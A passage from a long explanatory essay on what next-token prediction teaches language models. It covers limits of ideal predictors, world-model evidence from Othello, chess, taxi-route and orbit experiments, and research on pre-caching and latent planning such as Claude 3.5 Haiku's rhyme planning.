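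Nobody has to find the checkers for this to be useful, because a slightly larger network could contain the original model, the checker and the correction. If a useful checker exists, the best network of the larger size must therefore have a noticeably lower loss than the best one of the smaller size. So when the larger size brings almost no improvement, no useful checker can exist. The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so it can fall noticeably at only a limited number of sizes, and a size chosen at random will usually be one that leaves no useful checker.

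Cao and Vempala give the example of training documents made up of correct multi-step calculations. If a small network can check the steps, a model that meets the theorem's conditions will produce correct steps over stretches of up to $k$ tokens, apart from the small tolerance. It needs no separate training in arithmetic. But its output is always measured against the training text, so if one calculation in ten there were wrong, a model that passed every test would also get about one in ten wrong.

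The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size, but not transformers. It also assumes that training reaches the lowest loss possible for the network's size, which real training often doesn't do. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that training may settle on a solution that is only locally best, and that developers often stop before it settles. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text the method needs. Their test takes its openings from the training distribution, so their proof doesn't cover prompts unlike anything in the corpus.

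The most serious limit is running time. The number of nodes grows moderately with $k$, but the bound on running time grows exponentially. To correct the probability of the next token, the network in the proof sums over every possible continuation of $k$ tokens, just as the correct probability of "an" was a sum over nouns. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary, there are about $10^{54}$ continuations of ten tokens. The theorem shows that a fairly small network can contain the necessary knowledge, but computing predictions from it might take impossibly long.

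### Easy to write, hard to predict

A cleverer proof could reduce the running time for some kinds of text, but probably not for all. Cao and Vempala's main example is a document such as "The prime factors of 3763 are 53 × 71." A program can write documents like this with enormous numbers by picking two large primes at random, multiplying them, and printing the product first. A next-token predictor is given the product and has to find the primes. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for large numbers, and some widely used encryption relies on that difficulty.

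If factoring large numbers is hard, as most experts believe, then no reasonably fast next-token predictor can correctly write documents that give a number followed by its factors. Cao and Vempala prove that once the numbers are long enough, the distribution of documents such a model writes is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the real one, where 1 means no overlap. A checker could detect the wrong answers just by multiplying the proposed factors.

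The difficulty comes from the order of the text. If the document read "53 × 71 = 3763", the predictor would only have to multiply. The chain rule guarantees that the right next-token probabilities exist in either order, but computing them may take far more work than writing the document did.

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever disputed the idea that next-token prediction could only match human performance and never surpass it. The factoring documents support him at least about the task, which has no such ceiling, because whoever writes the document only needs to multiply, while a perfect predictor of it must be able to factor. But they also undermine part of his position, because a task can require an ability that no amount of training will supply. A real model would spread its probability over plausible digits and incur the resulting loss. The professor's answer raises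 the same problem. The transcript leaves out a long silence, and a model that has to start answering at once may be unable to do the equivalent work in time.

### What the text leaves out

In *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (2026), Francesco Corielli objects that even unlimited computing power wouldn't give a predictor information that isn't in the text. What people write depends on the words they have already written, but also on facts, goals and physical circumstances, most of which they never write down. A model trained on text alone can at best learn how texts continue on average, across all the circumstances in which people might have written the same words.

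*The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) gives the example of a source that produces only 0s and 1s. The source has two hidden states, one in which it strictly alternates and one in which it tosses a fair coin for each symbol. Suppose that both states are equally likely at first, that the state stays fixed (Corielli lets it change occasionally), and that the text so far is 0101. An alternating source is eight times as likely as a coin to produce this text, so the ideal predictor gives alternation a probability of 8/9. It then gives 0 as the next symbol a probability of 8/9 plus half of the remaining 1/9, or about 0.94. If the source is actually tossing a coin, the true probability is 0.5. The predictor has still made no mistake, and more training text wouldn't change its answer.

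Corielli calls this "false authority", which is slightly unfair, because about 94% of all texts that begin 0101 do continue with 0. The predictor's confidence is right on average, and a person who saw only those four symbols could do no better. The text alone is not always enough, but documents often contain clues to their circumstances. In an example from *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), the sentence "We went to a nearby bar" affects which orders are plausible later in the text. A predictor that used only the last few words might miss this and predict a three-course meal. Sutskever adds that facts about the world can slowly find their way into text. He told Huang that models trained only on text had still learned that red is more like orange than like blue. He thinks that enough text can often make up for missing pictures.

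That reply works for general facts, which many people write about, but not for the circumstances of one conversation. If a user doesn't mention that they are pregnant, a trillion tokens about pregnancy won't reveal it. The model needs outside information, which it could get by asking the user, searching or taking a measurement. In Corielli's example, the text gives alternation a probability of 8/9, so a signal that the source is a coin makes the coin the more likely explanation only if the signal is right more than 8/9 of the time, or about 89%. A signal that is right 95% of the time lowers the predicted probability of 0 from 0.94 to about 0.65, which is still above the coin's 0.5. The model must also have learned to treat such signals as evidence.

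### The ideal predictor and the trained network

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out exactly which facts about the world an ideal predictor has to represent. He imagines a predictor that receives the text so far, $C$, along with a code, $X$, for the state of the world, $W$. The code may treat several states as one. The lowest possible loss on the next token, $Y$, is then

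$$L^{*}=H(Y\mid C,W)+I(Y;W\mid C,X)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even when the state is known. The second is the extra loss from treating different states as the same, and it is zero only if those states give the same next-token probabilities in practically every context in training. An ideal predictor must therefore distinguish any two states that affect the training text differently, but distinguishing other states does not reduce its loss.

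Suppose every training text describes two species of mushroom in the same words. A model can treat them as one species without increasing its loss, but then be unable to tell a user which one is poisonous. Dalla Riva also predicts that a model under pressure to stay simple will first drop the distinctions that reduce loss the least, which could include the culprit's name in a detective novel.

He presents this as a theorem about the best possible predictor, but training can produce a much worse one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a simple planning task for which a perfect predictor existed that training did not find. The models instead learned a shortcut that fit the training data, then failed completely when they had to generate answers themselves.

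Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, separates two ways a network can fall short of the ideal. Its internal representation may have lost information that the next token depends on, or its final stage may misuse information that is there. Both raise the loss, so a researcher can't tell from the loss alone whether a model that names the wrong murderer failed to represent the clues or represented them and failed to use them.

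## Does predicting sequences give a model of the world behind them?

Much of the evidence about what networks learn from prediction comes from small networks that researchers trained from scratch on sequences of moves, turns or planetary positions. To test whether a network represents the world behind its data, researchers first have to specify what a correct representation looks like. That is easy for a board game or a solar system, but nobody knows how to do it for the plot of a murder mystery. Researchers usually ask whether such a small network has learned a "world model". Results have been mixed, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term lacks a precise definition.

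### Three meanings of "world model"

In the most modest sense, a world model is a record of the current state of the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner using a camera. The world is the living room, and the world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. By their definition, the network uses this world model if it computes its motor commands from that position. They also require that the record not be a trivial by-product of the data or the task. In a board game, for instance, the list of moves so far already shows which squares have a piece on them, so finding that information inside a network is little evidence of a world model.

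Their definition leaves out the effects of actions, which are central to what "world model" means in reinforcement learning. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes a large network that learns how an environment looks and changes, and a small controller that uses what the network has learned to perform a task. A survey with the same title, *World Models* (2026), defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. A world model for the vacuum cleaner would need to include its position and also rules, such as that driving at a wall doesn't move it forward.

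In the most demanding sense, a model of the world is causal structure that a network can reuse. Someone who has a floor plan and knows how the robot moves can work out how long the room will take to clean, or what will happen if the sofa moves. A network might have an accurate record of the state without the rules for how it changes, or have both in a form that only helps with the task it was trained on.

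### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but a list of moves such as "C4, E3, F6" doesn't include these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer GPT to continue such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. The team gave it neither the rules nor any information about the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on a much smaller collection of championship games. On new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship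 games, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether the network was reciting games it had memorised, the team removed every training game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained it again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A probe with one extra layer got 1.7% wrong when reading activations from the network's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the probe alone couldn't account for the low error.

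A successful probe still doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. The moves determine the board position, so the activations could contain information about the board that doesn't affect the network's predictions.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board, for example with one white disc turned black, and let the network continue its calculation. If the network uses the board, its predictions should now be legal on the altered one. The team compared the legal moves on that board with the same number of the network's top predictions and counted the mismatches. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have been recalling similar games in those cases,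 because none exist.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network's internal code is simpler than it had seemed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white. A linear probe can't convert one code to the other because it computes a weighted sum, which can't reverse its answer on every second move. The researchers could change a disc's colour in the "mine" and "yours" code just by adding a vector to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

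They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, a shortcut may be enough to find the legal moves. Interventions on the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, so it seems to use more than one method.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They matched the models' internal features to the squares of the board with up to 99% accuracy, so the result isn't limited to one small network. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that training on next-token prediction can lead a network to form a record of the state and use it.

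### A chessboard that may go unused

Chess gave a different result. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each. In ordinary tests, the models trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The researchers then had the models play an adversary that always chose the legal move after which the model gave some illegal reply the highest probability.

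This adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a next-token model trained on 10 million random games. Against a model trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in only about 39% of games, but in 86% when each game began with 60 random legal moves, 30 by each player. The model had apparently learned to stay within the kinds of position that people reach, and had learned the rules less well for other positions.

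Balogh and Jelasity also trained probes to read the board. They calculated which changes to the activations would most affect the probe's reading and which would most affect the next-token prediction, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. One of their adversaries was designed to cause errors in the probe rather than the model. Of the illegal moves it provoked from the model trained on human games, only 19% were legal on the probe's board. The rest were illegal on that board too, but the model still predicted them. They conclude that in most of their models the probed board has no causal role in the prediction.

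That conclusion may be too strong, because the probes read only the last layer. A model could use the board in its middle layers, where the Othello interventions began, to find the legal moves and still have an unused copy of the board in its last layer. But the chess results show why researchers need interventions as well as probes, and why a very high rate of legal moves isn't enough evidence of a world model.

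### Valid turns on an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of how making legal moves can be weak evidence of a world model. Two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the grid and picks a column at random will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

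The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes. For new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a probe could read its current intersection 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection, the model often allowed different continuations from them. It scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it allowed the same ones. Another model was trained on random routes. To draw a map that fit the routes it produced, the researchers had to include streets with impossible directions and flyovers across other streets.

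These inconsistencies mattered when the researchers introduced detours. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with other legal turns reduced its share of valid routes from 99% to under 70%. The model trained on random wanderings still produced valid routes 74% of the time when 75% of its turns were random detours. Both models had the same training objective, so the objective alone doesn't explain the shortest-route model's failure. Its training routes contained few examples of what to do after a wrong turn.

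### How the inductive bias probe works

Rerouting is only one new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) develops a more general test, the inductive bias probe, based on what a trained network most readily learns next.

Any small set of examples fits many rules. A learner has to favour some rules over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. If someone who understands Othello learns a new fact about the position after one sequence of moves, they will assume that the fact also holds after any other sequence that leads to the same position. A network that has learned the board as its model of the game should generalise in the same way.

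In one of the team's tasks, the lattice, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five and at each step goes right (R), goes left (L) or stays put. The walks R and RRL both end at position 2. The researchers first train a network to predict the next step of such walks. They then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled walks, and record the labels it predicts for other walks. They repeat this for 100 sets of examples, starting from the same pretrained network each time. If the examples don't include position 4, either label is acceptable there, so the researchers measure whether the predictions are consistent rather than correct.

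Write $\phi(x)$ for the state that a sequence $x$ leads to and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the network's answer after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB}=P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

with probabilities taken over pairs of sequences and over datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects state, by giving R and RRL the same label. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by not treating position 2 as though it were position 4. A network that always answered 1 would respect state perfectly but distinguish nothing, so the test needs both. The team rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

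The table gives results for a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. After pretraining, each network's top choice was legal more than 99% of the time in both games.

| Network | Lattice: respects state | Lattice: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
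| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the lattice, pretraining made the transformer better at respecting state, but it still scored less than half. The LSTM did much better, perhaps because it has to carry the walker's position forward in its memory, whereas a transformer can look back over the whole walk at every step. In Othello, pretraining didn't help the transformer respect state and made it worse at distinguishing states.

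The pretrained transformer was especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. This is roughly what we would expect from Dalla Riva's analysis, since telling such boards apart hardly helps to predict the next move. It may also partly explain why networks represent some Othello squares worse than others.

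Another of the team's results suggests how these scores can be consistent with the Othello-GPT interventions. They fine-tuned transformers to report throughout a game whether black or white had more discs, which depends on the whole board. The pretrained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't been pretrained. The pretrained network therefore seems to contain a good deal of information about the board, even though it doesn't base its generalisations on the board when it has only a few examples.

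### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to problems that Kepler's geometry doesn't cover. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law.

They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were very accurate. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from guessing that the planet would stay where it was.

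In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team used a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities, fine-tuning the transformer on 100 small datasets in which the answer was a simple function of this state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between the planet and the sun, which Newton's law gives as

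$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. To see what law the predictions followed, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. For another, it returned $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When the researchers gave the true state to a very simple learning method and repeated the search, they recovered Newton's law all five times.

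The experiment shows that the network's predictions didn't follow Newton's law or any other single law. These formulas don't mean that the network was calculating cosines of cosines, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers. If the predictions are poor, the formula partly describes their errors.

A fairer objection is that the force on a planet can't be predicted from positions alone, because it depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. The team had largely allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within the orbit. They also pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$, which is also wrong.

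### How Liu and colleagues got ellipses, then forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to three choices in how the team had set up the problem.

The first was the way Vafa and colleagues turned coordinates into tokens. They cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and treated every bin as a separate word. Training starts with a random vector for each bin, so at first the vectors do not reflect that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and far from bin 6,000. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned the layout of the bins only roughly. The best linear probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, and the points of a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds. The force depends on distance, which is hard to compute without an accurate map.

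In a simpler experiment with waves, they measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.

The obvious alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train it to minimise the squared error. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues found that this was because errors accumulated. Like a language model, the network generates from its own earlier output, and its small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust. With the best noise level, continuous coordinates beat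 bins at every dataset size they tried.

This network still didn't represent forces very precisely. With 100 past positions as context, a linear probe recovered the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 and the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, so the network's model resembled Kepler's, which describes orbits as ellipses. When the researchers limited its attention to the last two positions, the $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

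A standard approximation shows why two positions are enough. If $\mathbf r_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ the time between steps, $G$ the gravitational constant and $M$ the sun's mass, then for small steps

$$\mathbf r_{i+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_{i-1}-\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_i}{|\mathbf r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions has little curve to extrapolate, so computing the last term is probably the easiest way to predict the third position.

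The short window, which Liu and colleagues describe as a minimal assumption, builds in an important fact about mechanics, that the future depends on the present position and velocity and not on the rest of the past. They had to know this to choose a window of two. Their problem was also easier because they used one planet at a time and the same value of $GM$ for every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position and the network never had to infer a mass. They showed that linear probes can read the force from the network, but they didn't test this with interventions. They also didn't repeat the test that the original network had failed, learning a new task from a few examples, so they haven't shown that their network can reuse Newton's law.

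### Prediction, architecture and data

Liu and colleagues trained all their networks to predict the next position. Some came to represent ellipses and others forces, depending on how much of the past they received as input. These results nevertheless refute one explanation of the original failure, that predicting the next position can't lead a transformer to represent forces.

The same experiments challenge Sutskever's argument that better prediction means more understanding. The networks with long windows predicted orbits more accurately than those with short ones, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose the network with the lowest error would therefore have picked one that had learned Kepler's ellipses over one that had learned Newton's laws. The long-window networks did learn something about the world, since planets do move in ellipses, but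 that knowledge is less useful once a third body pulls the planet off its ellipse.

Planning problems provide separate evidence that architecture matters. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers to judge which actions are possible in tasks such as stacking blocks. In block stacking, whether the gripper is free depends on the last action that affected it. Ordinary attention can spread over many earlier actions, so they also tried stick-breaking attention, which gives more weight to the most recent relevant one.

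All three versions were almost perfect on training sequences of up to 50 actions. On sequences of up to 200 actions with eight blocks, the version with stick-breaking attention judged every action correctly in 99.8% of sequences, while the two standard versions did so in only 24% and 36%. But the researchers could use short sequences to extract explicit rules from all three networks, and a conventional planning program solved every test problem with those rules. The standard versions had learned the right rules for how the state changes but couldn't apply them reliably over long sequences.

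This training gave the model more information than ordinary next-token training does. The data marked which actions were impossible, and special tokens described the start and end states. A list of legal moves never includes an illegal one, and a network trained on expert games can't easily learn whether a missing move is illegal or just bad.

### What the toy networks say about large language models

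Small networks are useful mainly for showing what is possible. Training Othello-GPT to predict moves produced a record of the board state that the network uses, while the orbit transformer predicted almost perfectly but failed to generalise by the underlying law. These results don't establish how often either outcome occurs in a model trained on trillions of tokens of text.

The training data is also very different. The orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates, while a language model's training text includes textbook statements of Newton's law and many worked problems that use it. Applying the law therefore directly improves the language model's predictions. The model can learn the law from text instead of inferring it from orbits, though it still has to identify when gravity is relevant.

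Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. The result suggests that the models didn't infer the law from unlabelled numbers, but it doesn't show that they hadn't learned it.

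The 2024 paper found a similar gap in ordinary language. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about who sits in which of three seats. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is now an old model and the puzzles are tiny, but the result shows that a model can give the right answers without a consistent record of the possibilities.

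Some early failures depended on the test. In 2023, Kim and Schuster asked language models to track objects as they moved between boxes, and text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters failed completely. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) uses natural stories instead. On these, models with fewer than a billion parameters can track people and things, and language models can do better than human readers. Models learned from stories, so it isn't surprising that they track the state of things better in a story than in a list of boxes.

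Predicting the effects of an action is harder. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds with many agents, where a game engine supplies the true hidden state and can calculate what would happen if an agent acted differently. The models have to forecast events, infer what they can't see, and predict the results of interventions. Overall scores on the benchmark correlate more closely with real-world forecasting skill than with general ability. Yet even when their forecasts were accurate, the models were often wrong about the intermediate states and the size of an action's effects. The paper describes current models as "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators" of such worlds. Like the orbit transformer, they can be good at predicting what will happen next but much worse at predicting what would happen if something changed.

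## Do language models prepare for more than the next token?

Language models can represent more than they need to predict the next token, even though the training loss at each position in a text scores only that prediction. Othello-GPT, the small network that learned to continue lists of moves, represents the discs even on squares that make no difference to the next legal move. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it can represent the line's last word before it writes the first. The way training works largely explains the Othello case. Researchers disagree about how many models represent later words in advance, as Claude did.

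### How training produces features that don't help yet

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces these features to the gradient, the calculation that determines how training adjusts each parameter. A feature here is a piece of information that the network stores as a direction in its activations.

Take the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are missing" and the feature "this noun is plural" at the position of "keys". The next token is "to", which is about as likely after "key", so the feature is little help there. Training can still produce it, because the gradient reaches the parameters by three routes:

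1. **Direct learning.** The loss at a position favors features that help predict the very next token. In the shorter sentence "The keys are missing", knowing that "keys" is plural helps to predict "are" straight away.
2. **Pre-caching.** Later positions can attend to "keys". In the longer sentence, the loss on "are" therefore sends a signal back through attention to the activations at "keys", and training adjusts the parameters that computed them.
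3. **Circuit sharing.** A transformer uses the same parameters at every position. If it learns to detect plurals because this helps in the shorter sentence, it will also detect them in the longer one, whether or not that helps with "to".

To separate the routes, the researchers pick one position and one layer and block any gradient that passes through the activations there. The part of the gradient from the immediate prediction that disappears is direct. The part from later predictions that disappears is pre-cached, and whatever remains is shared. For any position and layer, the parts add up exactly to the full gradient:

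$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla_\theta L_{\text{shared}}$$

### Training without pre-caching

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced the term "pre-caching" and a way to train models without it, called myopic training. In myopic training, later positions can still read the activations at earlier ones, but the losses at later positions can't change how the network computes those activations. If myopic training makes a model worse, the difference measures how much pre-caching helps.

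The first experiment used a task that requires preparing for later outputs. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. With probability $p$, it instead has to output a sum of sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, so it's better to compute each one as its number arrives. At $p=0.01$, any given sine has about a 90% chance of never being useful. The ordinary network computed them in advance anyway and reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

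Rofin and colleagues used a task closer to language. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first half. The obvious two-layer solution is for each position to record whether the previous token was "A", so that later positions can find the right tokens. This record has no immediate use during the first half, because the next token is random. No myopic network learned the task. The researchers also blocked circuit sharing by giving the network separate parameters for the two halves. The record was least reliable in myopic networks with separate parameters.

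Predicting ordinary text seems to need less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's design on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of context. The myopic model, which could devote all its computation to the next token, was slightly better than the normal model on the first few tokens but soon fell behind.

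They concluded that small language models mostly leave "breadcrumbs", meaning that the features that help with the next token also happen to help later. In a second experiment, on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the benefit of pre-caching grew with model size. But those models had already been pretrained normally, so some of the drop in performance from myopic training may have come from having to unlearn what they had learned.

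Rofin and colleagues found a much bigger difference in tiny models trained on simple children's stories. The loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 for myopic models, which were trained without pre-caching. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens with normal training and about 27 with myopic training. Yet probes could read parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple syntax doesn't need pre-caching. Pre-caching helped models represent how far into the original story a passage came, which depends on more than the grammar of a sentence.

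The tiny models lost six times as much as the larger GPT-2 model, which is odd because pre-caching is supposed to matter more in larger models. The passages were the same length in both experiments, so the difference probably comes from the kind of text or the details of training. The gap in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to language models in general.

### Why Othello-GPT represents irrelevant squares

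The three routes help reconcile two findings about Othello. Interventions showed that the network represents the board and uses that representation, but the inductive bias probe showed that it tends to confuse boards that have the same legal moves.

Rofin and colleagues trained an Othello network and fitted a probe to each square. They then repeated the training with the same random starting point and order of games, and measured at each step how far each part of the gradient moved the network's representation of a square towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. Higher numbers mean a larger contribution, and an interval that includes zero means no clear effect.

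| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning provides no clear training signal for squares that are irrelevant to the next move, so the network represents them less well. Probes were less accurate on these squares at every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. The squares still get some training signal from pre-caching, because a disc that doesn't matter now may matter three moves later. They get more from circuit sharing, because the same squares matter in other positions, where the network uses the same parameters.

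So learning to predict many different moves with one set of parameters was enough to give the network a rough model of the whole board, without a separate incentive to build one. This board model was least detailed where detail was least useful for predicting the next move.

### When does preparation count as planning?

Recording that "keys" is plural prepares for a later verb, but it doesn't involve choosing a later word and writing towards it. Researchers call that implicit or latent planning, because the plan is in the activations and not in the text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require two things:

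- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that make the planned one fit.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". If a model already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", then it has planned forward. But it hasn't planned backward, because the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

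Both conditions are about causes, so a probe can't establish either. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model has nothing to plan.

### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence for both kinds of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that it had improvised, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

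To find out, the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of Claude's computation using 30 million features, many of which stand for recognisable concepts. They then traced which features led to "rabbit". Several were active on the newline token at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

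The researchers then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. The features for "rabbit" had been promoting features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". The researchers also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. This made "green" a likely last word when they did it at the newline, but had no effect at other tokens.

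In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. Sometimes the whole line changed to suit the word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" version was "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, a bot named Claude "tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to prepare for "green". The 70% figure counts both lines as successes, so it measures forward planning much better than backward planning.

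Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not have planned the others, or the imitation network may have lacked the right features. The researchers also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The couplet shows that a model trained to predict tokens can plan a line around its last word, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

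### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour with a much simpler method, which let them test 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They collected opening lines for ten families of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", with 105 lines in each. For 85 lines per family, they averaged a model's activations at the end of the line. The difference between two averages gives a steering vector:

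$$s=1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{-ain}}-\bar{x}_{\text{-ick}})$$

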